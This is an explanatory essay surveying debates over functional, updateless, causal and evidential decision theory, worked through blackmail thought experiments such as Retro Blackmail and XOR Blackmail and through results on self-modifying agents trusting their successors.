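Another commenter noticed that MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the forecast was about what she does when Left is empty. She can then adopt the policy "Left if it is empty, Right if there is a bomb", and UDT recommends Right, as MacAskill does. UDT recommends Left only if the simulation also saw a bomb. The commenter thought this second version does count against applying UDT to human beings. If she might be the simulation, taking Left helps the real agent outside, but a person who cares specifically about herself may not want to burn for the sake of a copy, and UDT doesn't allow for that kind of selfishness.

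### How the forecast has to be connected to the choice

An agent who refuses to pay the dollar must assume that her reasoning bears on the blackmailer's forecast. MacAskill points out that a predictor can be reliable without modelling anyone's reasoning. For example, if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two, the predictor could just ask where people come from. FDT treats this as a mere correlation, so it recommends taking both boxes. Similarly, a blackmailer might leave Scots alone because few of them pay. A Scot's refusal does nothing to keep him away, so if he threatens her anyway, FDT recommends paying. It would recommend refusing only if the blackmailer were accurate because he had worked out how she would decide.

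MacAskill doubts that anyone can draw this line sharply. One could gradually make a simple physical process that happens to correlate with people's choices more like a person forecasting them, and at some point a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation. He also describes a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when ours would not. It computes the same sums as ours if the sign means the opposite there, and different ones if it doesn't. He concludes that there is no fact about which algorithm a physical process is running until somebody interprets its outputs, and so no fact about whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

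*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, published on 29 June 2026 in the newsletter Bentham's Bulldog and on two online forums, took this further. Its main charge is that FDT recommends nothing at all. Applying FDT requires knowing how a predictor's algorithm would differ if the agent's algorithm gave an output that it mathematically cannot give, and the post argues that there is no fact about this unless the two algorithms are identical. The post also offers a new case. Suppose a gene matches people's choices in Newcomb's problem 99.9 per cent of the time. One predictor tests for the gene. Another simulates the agent and errs in exactly the cases where the gene doesn't match the choice, so the two predictors always make the same forecast. According to the post, FDT recommends taking two boxes against the first predictor and one against the second. But if their forecasts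 never differ, it shouldn't matter which of them filled the boxes.

The replies on LessWrong were mostly hostile, and several dealt with these arguments directly. One commenter answered that FDT recommends taking two boxes in both cases, because if the simulation always agrees with the gene, a different decision by the agent wouldn't change what the simulation returns. This seems right if the agreement is guaranteed. If the agreement is only a coincidence, FDT does treat the two predictors differently, and its defenders have to explain why that is reasonable.

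Another commenter replied to the calculator example that the two calculators count as running the same algorithm, for this purpose, because knowing what one displays helps you work out what the other will display. This is a natural test, but it needs restricting. The post had already argued that if the agent just asks what she would expect on learning her algorithm's output, FDT turns into an updateless version of EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, she would learn something about her arteries from an output of "smoke", so she would abstain. Defenders want the test to include predictors and exclude lesions, but none of the replies gives a general rule that does this.

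Others replied that CDT has a similar gap. It relies on facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and the usual definitions of causal intervention are circular when examined closely. I think this weakens the charge that FDT is uniquely empty, though people agree much more often on what causal reasoning implies in ordinary cases. For the one-dollar demand, the gap matters most when the blackmailer has only a rough psychological picture of his target. If he has run an exact copy of her, both sides can see what FDT is meant to recommend.

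### What counts as doing better

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly by arguing that its followers end up with more utility. With the one-dollar demand and an error rate of one in ten million, whether they do depends on which agents we count. Among agents who have received a demand, payers lose a dollar each and refusers lose a million dollars each. Among all the agents the blackmailer considered, payers lose a dollar on average and refusers lose ten cents.

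Schwarz accepts that the wider count is of some interest, since an engineer would use it when building an agent to do well over its whole life. He also grants that FDT might serve wholly self-interested agents better than CDT in the real world. But in January 2019 he told a commenter that he preferred to test which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally win on that test, because a refuser gets no credit on it for the demands she never received. He added that he couldn't prove his test was more adequate.

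Neither count can settle the argument, because each theory does best by a measure that its opponents have no reason to accept. Counting only people who have received the demand amounts to updating on its arrival, as CDT requires, while counting everyone the blackmailer considered amounts to judging by the prior, as UDT requires.

James suggested treating thought experiments like the small tests that programmers run on their code. Each decision theory would be a program that returns a strategy, and each problem would be a program that scores strategies, so that one could see which theory gets the highest score every time. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what the scoring program should reward, and that FDT is only a sketch, whereas CDT and EDT have precise formulations. One clear benefit of James's proposal is that anyone writing the blackmailer as a program would have to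 state how often he errs and what he does when he errs, and the table above shows how much depends on those details.

MacAskill found several measures in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper: utility over a lifetime, average utility if the agent meets the same problem repeatedly, and expected utility at some unspecified moment. Demski proposed a single measure, expected utility by the agent's prior for the problem in question. MacAskill objected with a sandwich example. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. He argued that, by your prior, you should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replied that the prior is used to rank policies, and that even by the prior, "choose whichever I turn out to like" is better than "always choose avocado". This reply succeeds, and it also shows that the sandwich differs from the dollar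 because nobody decides whether to offer you hummus by predicting what you would do if you liked it.

### Problems that punish a theory

Someone could also set out to harm people who follow FDT. Schwarz imagines an environment where FDT agents can choose only between bad and worse options, while CDT agents get excellent ones. An engineer would then be foolish to build an FDT agent, however well it handled blackmail.

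Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and say that no decision theory can beat all others in every setting. They claim superiority for FDT only in what they call fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. The one-dollar demand is fair by that standard, because the blackmailer cares only whether she would pay, not which theory she follows. An environment that punishes agents for using FDT is unfair, because they could not escape the punishment by choosing differently.

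"Functional Decision Theory" gives no formal definition of fairness and describes one obstacle to finding one. Suppose someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who does what the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, although the rule refers only to actions. The paper proposes comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for matching a copy of himself, but it gives no general method for converting problems in this way.

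A reader of Schwarz's blog suggested a more ordinary example, which Schwarz tidied up. Alice gives Fred 20 dollars on Monday and asks for nine back on Friday, but she can't make him pay. She was amused to work out that FDT recommends returning the money. If it had recommended keeping the money, she would have given him only ten. If Fred follows FDT, he returns the nine dollars, because ending up with 11 is better than ending up with ten. If he follows CDT, he keeps all 20. Alice doesn't want to punish anyone, but the amount she gives depends on what FDT recommends, even when Fred doesn't follow it. I would class this with the copy, as a problem that the definition should exclude but doesn't clearly exclude.

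Schwarz has a more basic complaint about the word "depends". If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do best in fair problems. If it refers to causes, a defender of CDT can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box the agent cannot affect. The defender could say the same of a demand that has already arrived. FDT comes out ahead only if "depends" has the meaning FDT gives it.

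Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in the original Newcomb's problem, but the demon has put a million dollars in the opaque box only if she thinks the agent would take both boxes in the original. Everyone takes both boxes in the new case, so people disposed to take one box in the original leave with 1,000 dollars, and those disposed to take two leave with 1,001,000. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness between the two cases, since each demon rewards people for a disposition.

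Yudkowsky and Soares's definition does separate Newcomb's problem from Newcomb's Revenge. An agent can get the million in Newcomb's problem through what she predictably does there, but not in Newcomb's Revenge, where the demon looks only at what she would do in a different problem. Still, an agent choosing what sort of person to become has to consider both demons, and the better disposition depends on which one she is more likely to meet. A commenter argued that we meet the first kind all the time, whenever someone judges our character before trusting us, and hardly ever the second. Schwarz replied that this may assume that people care only about money or comfort. Real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, and if we count those concerns, fewer everyday situations have the structure of Newcomb's problem.

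### Pride instead of a new theory

Schwarz uses the same thought to explain successful refusal in another way. In his post on FDT, Stormy has found out about an indiscretion of Donald's and considers blackmailing him. If Donald refuses and exposes her, both of them suffer, and he would rather pay. But if he is so proud that he would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, refusing is what he most wants to do, and CDT recommends it. If Stormy can see this, she leaves him alone. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. Evolution may have done something similar with us.

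Pride protects Donald as well as FDT would, provided that Stormy can recognise it, and it requires no suppositions about mathematical functions. But it is less discriminating. To refuse a one-dollar demand backed by a million-dollar threat, an agent must value not giving in at more than 999,999 dollars. If her pride is that strong and takes no account of the blackmailer's accuracy, she will also refuse a blackmailer who mistakenly threatens one in every thousand refusers. That policy costs her 1,000 dollars on average, whereas an FDT agent would pay the dollar. She may not regret refusing, since she values not giving in more than the money she loses. But someone who started out caring only about money would not choose to become this proud if he could have a policy that varied with the error rate.

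James objected that if we change what the agent wants, we lose the distinction between goals and strategies, along with any standard for comparing decision theories. This is fair as a complaint about method, because if we may alter the utilities whenever a theory gives an unwelcome result, no case can count against the theory. But Schwarz uses pride to explain why refusers often prosper, and he still thinks that an agent without pride should pay.

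### Commitment instead of rational choice

MacAskill would assess acts and people separately, each by their own effects, under what he calls global causal decision theory. Paying the dollar can then be the right act, even though someone who refuses blackmail is the right sort of person to be if others can tell that she refuses. Her refusal is an irrational act that comes from a disposition it was rational to have.

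A proposal posted on LessWrong on 8 July 2026, nine days after the attack from Bentham's Bulldog, goes further and gives the two camps different subjects. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, while commitment theory would study what an agent should bind herself to before she has to choose. Everyone agrees that she should commit to refusing if she can do so before a good predictor decides whether to blackmail her. The proposal generalises this into a single commitment, made now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. An agent who makes it will act as FDT recommends, but she need not believe that she controls the past or that refusing is rational once the demand has come. If she refuses the dollar and is ruined, she has kept her commitment and had very bad luck. In Bomb she takes Left for the same reason. On this view, whether a human could go through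 with that is a question for psychology.

This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, and much of it fits what Schwarz already believed. He is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that ideally rational agents need to be able to bind themselves, but he thinks an agent who has done so no longer decides anything when the time comes. She carries out the earlier plan like an automaton. He can therefore allow that a rational person might end up refusing to pay the dollar, while denying that anyone could rationally decide on the spot to refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject that distinction, since they think refusing is the rational decision even for someone who never thought about blackmail until the demand arrived.

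The general commitment also faces the difficulty that Schwarz raised with Newcomb's Revenge. It is worth adopting only if the agent expects to meet more people who reward it than punish it. That seems a reasonable expectation for blackmail, but the commitment, like any other precommitment, can influence only blackmailers who have not yet studied her.

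## A blackmailer who holds the agent's original source code

Committing to refuse helps only if the blackmailer's forecast reflects the commitment. In Counterfactual Blackmail, a CDT agent could protect herself by committing to refuse before the researcher took her code. Soares and Fallenstein describe a harder case, Retro Blackmail, in which this does not work.

The sums are the same as before (150 million dollars each if the virus runs, 100 million to stop it), and the researcher again needs to be confident that she will pay. This time he has her *original* source code, the program as it stood when she first ran. After he gets it, and before he decides whether to release the virus, she can rewrite herself so that she would never pay him. She knows all of this. He knows that she can rewrite herself, so he tries to work out from the original code whether the program would do so, and what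 it would do if he then demanded money.

An outside observer would say she should rewrite herself to refuse blackmail. The researcher would see from her original code that she would do this when she got the chance, and he would leave her alone. CDT still recommends that she keep her code as it is.

### Why a causal agent declines the rewrite

It helps to picture the forecast as a copy of the original program running on the researcher's own computer. The copy considers the same opportunity to rewrite itself. Nothing the agent does on her machine has any physical effect on his, so under CDT she treats the copy's choice as settled and asks what she should do in each case. Her payoffs, in millions of dollars, are:

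| | The copy rewrites itself | The copy does not |
|---|---|---|
| She rewrites herself | 0 | −150 |
| She does not | 0 | −100 |

If the copy rewrites itself, the researcher expects a refusal and releases nothing, so it makes no difference whether the agent rewrites herself. If the copy doesn't, he releases the virus, and she is better off if she can still pay. Declining the rewrite is never worse and may be 50 million better, so she declines. The copy runs the same program and declines too, and she ends up paying 100 million.

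An agent who follows UDT or FDT ignores two of the four cells, because one program facing one choice can't accept in one place and decline in another. The remaining cells are worth 0 for accepting and −100 for declining, so she would accept. But she doesn't need the rewrite, because she would refuse to pay anyway, and the researcher can see that in her original code.

The CDT agent might even pay to avoid the rewrite. Suppose her owners are about to install it. If she thinks the copy will decline with probability *p*, she expects the installation to cost her 50*p* million. Soares and Fallenstein give 49 million as a price she would pay if *p* were 1, and note that she could consistently be that certain, depending on how one draws the causal graph. If *p* were one half, her limit would be 25 million. If she pays 49 million to keep her old code and then 100 million to the researcher, she loses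 149 million, whereas an agent willing to accept the rewrite would lose nothing. She still counts this as saving one million, because she thinks the rewrite would have cost her 150 million.

She would decline the rewrite even if it were offered before the researcher obtained the code, because he will read the original version whenever he gets it. That version was already in her past when she started running, so by CDT's standards she can't affect it.

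### What CDT would put in its own place

CDT agents often have reasons to rewrite themselves. Arbital describes one who expects to face Newcomb's problem and pays an assistant $100 to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves behind the box containing $1,000. If she later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, she pays another $100 to do so, even though she believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the other box empty. An agent who could rewrite her own code would not need the assistant. One might therefore hope that an intelligent system that started out with CDT would repair its own decision theory, so its programmers would not need to work out a better one.

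Soares and Fallenstein reject this hope, using the example of an agent who will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself. She can rewrite herself before the copying, and each copy can rewrite itself again afterwards. Before the copying, CDT recommends a rewrite that makes her cooperate, because it will cause both copies to cooperate and earn her 2 instead of 1. If she misses that chance, CDT recommends against the same rewrite afterwards, even though her preferences have not changed, because the other copy's decision no longer causally depends on hers.

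A CDT agent who foresees this will want to prevent it. According to Soares and Fallenstein, the successor she chooses at time *t* will always do whatever would have been best by the causal reasoning available at *t*. Arbital gives an example in which she gains the power to rewrite herself at 7 a.m. and may face Newcomb's problem at 9. She wants her later self to take one box if the predictor will scan her at 8, because her rewrite will affect the prediction, but to take both if it scanned her at 6. Yet the predictor foresees the rewrite equally well in either case and expects the same program to be running at 9. For the same reason, she would want to cooperate with a clone created after 7 and defect against one created before 7, even though the older clone rewrites itself at 7 in the same way.

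People who work on these theories call this successor Son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any programs descended from it will also treat correlations from before its creation as outside their control. The researcher in Retro Blackmail holds a program older than any rewrite, so every successor pays him. They would also pay anyone else who had kept the original program and could use it to make predictions.

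Arbital presents this as a general description of the successor, not a theorem, and the details depend on what the CDT agent expects to meet. If she expected someone to reward programs that choose options alphabetically, she might turn herself into such a program. But expecting to meet predictors and blackmailers, as she ordinarily would, gives her no causal reason to refuse a blackmailer who works from her original code.

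### Choosing a policy by causal standards

Choosing a policy before updating on the demand makes a CDT agent refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail but not in Retro Blackmail. Let *p* now be the probability that the copy on the researcher's computer would pay. Since he releases the virus only when the copy would pay, a policy of paying costs the agent 100*p* million on average, and refusing costs her 150*p* million. In Counterfactual Blackmail, her policy affected *p* because the researcher read the code containing that policy. In Retro Blackmail, her policy has no physical effect on the older program, so she holds *p* fixed, and paying costs less unless *p* is zero. Soares and Fallenstein therefore conclude that an updateless version of CDT still pays.

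She could try to fix this by choosing from an even earlier point of view, asking what she would have committed to before anybody wrote the original code. She would have committed to refusing, because that policy would then have gone into the code that the researcher later obtained. This deals with Retro Blackmail, but it requires her to evaluate the effects of a commitment from a time when she did not exist.

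The remedy depends on the two programs having a common origin. Suppose two teams that have never been in contact happen to write programs that reason identically, and the programs meet in a prisoner's dilemma. No commitment by one program, however early, would have caused the other to cooperate, yet each could work out that they will act alike. To handle both this case and Retro Blackmail, a theory has to be based on which procedure makes each decision rather than on when the programs became physically connected.

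### Priority in logic and priority in time

One choice is logically prior to another when the second depends on the first, for example through a prediction, regardless of which happens first. Suppose the researcher obtains the code on Monday, runs his copy on Tuesday, and writes down what it would do. On Wednesday the agent considers the rewrite, and on Thursday the researcher decides about the virus. Although his forecast comes a day before her choice, he wrote down "refuses" because her procedure returns "refuse" in that situation. If he had copied the result wrongly into his notes, she would still have refused. Her choice is therefore logically prior to both his forecast and his decision about the virus.

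The output of her procedure has priority, not the physical event on Wednesday. If a hardware fault made her machine decline the rewrite on Wednesday, the result of Tuesday's run would be the same. She would lose her priority if the researcher had ignored the code and predicted her behaviour from the reputation of the company that built her. A blackmailer who chose his policy by predicting how she would respond to it could make a rival claim to priority, but the researcher only responds to what he finds.

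Some of the disagreement about Retro Blackmail is about which kind of priority matters for choice. A causal decision theorist can accept the whole Monday-to-Thursday story and still hold that, on Wednesday, the agent should take Tuesday's forecast as given. UDT and FDT instead have her ask what the forecast would have been if her procedure had returned something else, a question that is very hard to make precise.

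### Supposing that a program returned something else

A deterministic program returns only one output for a given input. If the agent's procedure returns "refuse", then "her procedure returns 'pay'" is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5". A logical counterfactual is the supposition that a fixed computation has an output other than its actual one. For Retro Blackmail, it needs to change the copy's output along with the agent's and, as a result, the forecast and the decision about the virus. It must not change anything that does not depend on her procedure, such as the damage the virus would do. It should also work when the researcher's model of her is only roughly right.

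Soares and Fallenstein discuss an attempt that, like TDT, adds a node for the agent's algorithm to a causal diagram. In Retro Blackmail, drawing arrows from that node to the agent's action and to the researcher's prediction immediately gives the right answer.

But nobody knows how to draw such a diagram in general. If the agent has a molecular description of the world, she must find out which molecules are running her algorithm, even if someone has translated it into another programming language or deliberately scrambled it. CDT has an easier version of this problem, because she only has to identify some part of the physical world as her act.

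Finding all the exact copies would not be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. A person can see that this opponent depends partly on the agent's algorithm and partly on chance, but there is no general method for deriving a diagram of that dependence from a description of the world. A blackmailer with an imperfect model of the agent is even harder to represent, because his reasoning may never refer to her algorithm. Arbital acknowledges a similar limit in TDT, whose diagrams may be unable to represent anything more complicated than one exact algorithm running in two places.

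The proof-based version of UDT doesn't need diagrams, because any proof about where a policy leads must already account for the agent's copies. Its weakness is that in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything. Suppose the procedure examines a program that consists of a single instruction to refuse. It is easy to prove that this program does not pay, so "if the program pays, the loss is zero" is also provable, as is any other statement that begins "if the program pays". If the procedure happens to consider paying first, it will therefore report that paying is the best policy for this program.

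The procedure avoids this mistake when it evaluates itself. Suppose there were a proof that it never returns some policy. That policy would then count as leading to the best outcome, so the procedure would return it, contradicting the proof. As long as arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen but aren't satisfied with it, because the procedure gets sensible answers about itself through a trick of self-reference and can still get nonsensical answers about a one-line program. They doubt that logical implication is the right way to define what "would happen" if a program returned something else.

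A natural way to handle fallible predictors is to give each policy its expected utility conditional on the program returning it. But an agent who knows what her program returns would be conditioning on an event of probability zero when she evaluated any other policy. Leaving a little probability for other outputs brings back a problem with EDT. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent who is almost certain to choose a poor act, and would choose the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged her. Conditional on choosing the best act, she expects to be damaged and need an expensive reset, so the best act looks bad. A blackmail target could make the same mistake if she took refusing as evidence that her hardware was faulty.

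### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that we have no good model for supposing something impossible. When mathematicians assume something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including a contradiction. If FDT's suppositions worked like that, supposing that FDT recommended two boxes in Newcomb's problem would imply that the opaque box was empty, that it held a million dollars and that it held a round square. The proof-based version has this same problem with the one-line program.

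A defender could reply that the supposition should not spread so far. Schwarz argues that the agent's revised probabilities would then no longer be probabilities in the usual sense. The agent presumably has to stay certain of elementary arithmetic, or she could not work out anything about the case. But elementary arithmetic entails that her procedure does not return the output she is supposing. She would be certain of the arithmetic and also certain that something it entails is false, which the probability calculus forbids. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT can use a theorem of Joyce's that derives expected utility maximisation from more basic constraints on preference. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities stay coherent when she supposes something.

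He also asks how much else should change when the agent imagines FDT giving different advice. Suppose FDT recommends refusing one blackmailer and paying another. When the agent imagines that FDT had recommended paying the first, should she assume that its advice about the second stays the same? If not, FDT could recommend an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

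Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Arbital holds that CDT agents also have to consider impossible scenarios, but it adds that some impossible suppositions are more reasonable than others. Someone who has to imagine that 91 is prime should at least imagine that it is always prime. She can do this without noticing anything wrong until she remembers that 7 times 13 is 91, whereas the claim that 91 is sometimes prime and sometimes composite is obviously absurd. On this view, a CDT agent who imagines accepting the rewrite while an exact copy declines it makes the more blatant mistake.

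A causal decision theorist may reply, as Arbital grants, that she is imagining a physical change and not thinking about algorithms at all. Schwarz also denies that CDT involves impossible scenarios. When he asks what would happen if you took one box, he imagines that your decision function returned "one box". For Retro Blackmail, he would still have to say whether the copy's function changes with yours, and a causal theorist will say that it doesn't. The example of 91 explains why that answer is strange on Arbital's view. But the example doesn't provide a method for working out what else changes, because someone who imagines that 91 is prime everywhere still has to decide what happens to 7 times 13.

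Schwarz wonders why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who refuses, which is an ordinary contingent claim because such agents are possible. This supposition would give the desired result in Retro Blackmail if the researcher's copy were of the same kind. It seems to work best for an agent who is unsure what her code does. If she knows exactly what it does, she has to imagine that her makers had written different code. She then needs to know which code they would have written and what else would have been different as a result.

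### When an updateless agent would keep its own theory

CDT recommends replacing itself before some problems, but in Retro Blackmail it recommends against the replacement that would help. Defenders of UDT would like to show that an agent who follows it has no reason to replace it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, set out conditions under which this is true. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent who has them is not motivated to change them. Earlier work on tiling studied agents who had to prove that their successors would act well, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. Roughly, the theorem prevents a consistent proof system from proving that everything it proves is true, so such an agent could not fully trust a successor who relied on the same system. The agents in *Understanding Trust* use probabilities, which avoids this obstacle.

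The simplest result concerns UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. Write π\* for the agent's own policy and eff(π) for the outward behaviour that a policy π leads to once any rewriting has taken effect. The assumption, called Policy Fairness, is that only this behaviour affects expected utility:

$$\text{if } \mathrm{eff}(\pi_1)=\mathrm{eff}(\pi_2),\ \text{ then }\ \mathbb{E}(u\mid \pi^*=\pi_1)=\mathbb{E}(u\mid \pi^*=\pi_2)$$

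In Retro Blackmail, an agent who rewrites herself as a refuser and then refuses has the same effective behaviour as one who pretends to rewrite herself and then refuses. The researcher cares only whether the agent would pay, so the two policies are worth the same to her. Every policy that involves rewriting has an equivalent one that doesn't, so an agent who uses UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite herself, though she may be indifferent.

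Some assumption about fairness seems unavoidable, because an environment could punish agents for staying as they are. Demski and colleagues are instead dissatisfied with the theorem because its agent makes all her decisions in one enormous calculation, so she never has to trust a later self whose choices she can't foresee. Realistic agents have to do some new thinking when they meet a new situation.

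They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, Dai's original version, which chooses the best response to one observation at a time. An agent who follows it can have a good reason to rewrite herself. Suppose an experimenter asks her twice to press a red or a green button, wiping her memory of the first try and telling her when she is on the second. Two greens earn her ten dollars, two reds earn five, and one of each earns nothing. If she thinks she probably presses red on the other try, red is the better choice on this one, and she may end up with five dollars. She would do better to rewrite herself to follow UDT 1.1.

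One of their theorems excludes such traps by assuming that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, she also rates each of its acts at least as highly as hers. With that assumption and Policy Fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a rewrite. Demski and colleagues call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, since the agent trusts herself only because we have assumed that she thinks well of her own decisions. Their more ambitious theorem reaches the same conclusion from five other conditions:

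- **Limited Self-Modification:** a rewrite changes her response to exactly one other observation and cannot force further rewrites.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** rewriting her response is worth the same as pretending to rewrite it when she would already have responded that way.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** if she leaves one of two choices to whatever the best joint plan turns out to be, she expects to do at least as well as with the best pair of acts she can specify now.
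- **Action Coordination:** she is certain that the act she would choose for one observation by itself is also part of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** she is certain that she follows UDT 1.0, though she need not know which acts it will lead her to choose.

Under these conditions, she can trust a later self because she knows how it decides, even if she can't predict what it will decide. The rewrite in Retro Blackmail is small enough to qualify if it changes only her response to the demand, but replacing her whole decision theory is too large a change. Faith in Joint Argmax is also a strong condition. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

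The theorems don't remove the difficulty about logical counterfactuals. They use ordinary conditional expectations about the agent's own policy, which make sense only while she doesn't know exactly what that policy is. The theorems also don't show that agents who start with a different theory will adopt UDT. A CDT agent who already exists when Retro Blackmail begins will still decline the rewrite.

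Demski and colleagues present all of this as mathematical sketches, and say that a realistic theorem would have to cover agents who have not yet worked out all the consequences of their beliefs. Such an agent takes a risk by following the policy that looked best at the outset, because her beliefs before she has done much thinking could be almost anything. She should use what she works out later unless she has a good reason to ignore it.

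A variant of counterfactual mugging shows when she would have such a reason. The predictor will toss a biased coin. On heads, he asks the agent for ten dollars, and on tails, he pays her 100 dollars if she would have handed over the ten on heads. Beforehand, he lets her watch some practice tosses, from which she can estimate the bias. If his payment depends on what she would do after seeing those particular tosses, she should use her estimate and hand over the ten dollars only if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If it depends on her average behaviour across all the practice tosses she might have seen, she should ignore them and hand over the ten dollars.

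Demski and colleagues want agents to treat the results of their own calculations in the same way. Demski had already worked with Martín Soto on a version of UDT for agents with limited computing power, but it was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem. *Understanding Trust* suggests further constraints on how such an agent's beliefs should fit together, and conjectures that some form of these constraints would be enough to prove one.

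## A letter that makes paying look like good news

In the cases so far, refusing helps because it makes the blackmailer less likely to do harm. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case they call Evidential Blackmail, in which the demand has no threat behind it. An agent who follows EDT pays, even though paying doesn't protect her from anything. The two worked out the case together, and Benya_Fallenstein (2014) had already published it in *Exploiting EDT*.

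The target is again a rich agent who trades on the stock market. There are rumours about the chief executive of a company she has invested in, and she thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would force him out and cost her 150 million dollars. An honest researcher, who has her source code and predicts her perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He then works out whether she would pay him 100 million dollars if he sent her a certain message. He sends it in exactly two situations:

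- (a) there is no scandal, and he predicts that she will pay;
- (b) there is a scandal, and he predicts that she will refuse.

In the message, he explains this procedure, tells her that either (a) or (b) is true without saying which, and asks for the money.

A payer receives the message whenever there is no scandal (99.6 per cent of the time), and pays 100 million. When there is a scandal, she hears nothing and loses 150 million. Her expected loss, in millions, is 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150, or 100.2. A refuser hears from the researcher only when there is a scandal and never pays him, so her expected loss is 0.004 × 150, or 0.6.

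Benya_Fallenstein points out that the researcher could have sold the agent his information instead, but that the information would not be worth much because a scandal is so unlikely. Even if it let her avoid the whole loss, it would save her only 0.6 million on average. By sending the message, he can expect 99.6 million from an agent who pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares use a household version called XOR Blackmail, which also appears in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017). ("XOR", or "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two things is true.) A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor learns whether the rumour is true and writes a letter asking her for $1,000. He sends it only if either the rumour is false and she will pay on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she will not pay.

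| Termites | Letter | Possible for | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | refuser | $1,000,000 |
| yes | no | payer | $1,000,000 |
| no | yes | payer | $1,000 |
| no | no | refuser | 0 |

The homeowner's policy doesn't affect whether she has termites, but it determines which two rows are possible. A payer gets the letter only if her house is sound, and a refuser gets it only if her house is infested. Termites cost her $1 million under either policy, so the only difference is that a payer loses $1,000 when her house is sound.

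Neither sender is a blackmailer in the ordinary sense, because neither threatens harm if the target refuses. The researcher has no virus to release, and the predictor did not put the termites there. Each only chooses the circumstances in which he contacts the target. Nor does a payer end up better informed than a refuser. A payer who knows the procedure can infer that she has termites if no letter comes, while a refuser gets a free warning whenever her house is infested.

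Refusing never provokes harm here, so the predictor's accuracy does not affect which policy is better. Payers and refusers suffer equally from termites, and payers also lose the money they send the predictor. In Counterfactual Blackmail, by contrast, paying could be the better policy if the blackmailer threatened too many refusers by mistake.

### Three ways to imagine refusing

An EDT agent who has received the letter asks what each act would tell her about her house. Paying would show that she has no termites, and refusing would show that she does:

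$$\mathbb{E}(V\mid \text{pay},\ \text{letter})=-1{,}000$$

$$\mathbb{E}(V\mid \text{refuse},\ \text{letter})=-1{,}000{,}000$$

She therefore pays, and she would pay any demand below a million.

The link between paying and having a sound house comes entirely from the rule for sending letters. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins in separate rooms and rings a bell only if they land differently. One coin is no evidence about the other before the bell rings, but afterwards anyone who sees heads on one can infer that the other is tails, even though neither coin affected the other. The letter corresponds to the bell, the agent's choice to one coin, and the presence or absence of termites to the other.

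A CDT agent ignores this link. After reading the letter, she assigns the same probability *p* to termites whether she pays or refuses, because paying does not cause a house to be sound. Her expected cost is 1,000,000*p* dollars if she refuses and 1,000 dollars more if she pays, so she refuses.

An FDT agent also refuses, but she reasons that paying would change the predictor's forecast, and therefore when he sends the letter. Paying would not change whether there are termites, so Soares and Levinstein say it would not improve her situation.

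Yudkowsky and Soares show the difference between CDT and FDT by asking two agents what would have happened if they had paid. Both agents have termites, received the letter and refused to pay. The CDT agent answers that she would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have lost another $1,000. As in Mechanical Blackmail, her answer assumes that a perfect predictor made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the blackmailer would have foreseen her payment and not sent her the letter.

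Soares and Levinstein blur this contrast slightly. Their FDT agent reasons, as a CDT agent would, that if she has termites and pays, she loses $1,001,000. But under FDT's own supposition, someone who would pay on receiving the letter doesn't receive it if she has termites, so she loses only the $1,000,000. Refusing is still better, because it saves her $1,000 whenever the house has no termites.

The two versions of the case differ considerably once the predictor can make mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares call substituting a fallible predictor a trivial exercise, though he would then have to write about what he predicts rather than what she will do. Suppose he is equally likely to be wrong about payers and refusers. In the stock-market case, an error rate of 1 per cent is enough to make an EDT agent refuse. Scandals are so rare that a refuser who gets the message has probably received it by mistake.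 If she refuses, her chance of a scandal is about 28 per cent, so her expected loss is 43 million, less than the 100 million he wants. She pays only if his error rate is below about 0.2 per cent.

In the termite case, the demand is tiny compared with the damage. If one house in ten is infested, an EDT agent pays even if the predictor is right only 51 per cent of the time. Her chance of termites is 10.4 per cent if she refuses and 9.6 per cent if she pays. That difference is worth about $7,200 to her, and the predictor asks for only $1,000. XOR Blackmail is the harder case for EDT because it doesn't need an extraordinary predictor.

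### Choosing the policy before the letter comes

An EDT agent who chose her policy by her prior would refuse. Before any letter arrives, being a payer is no evidence about termites or scandals, so she simply compares the two expected losses. In the stock-market case, these are

$$\mathbb{E}(U\mid \text{policy of paying})=-100.2\ \text{million}$$

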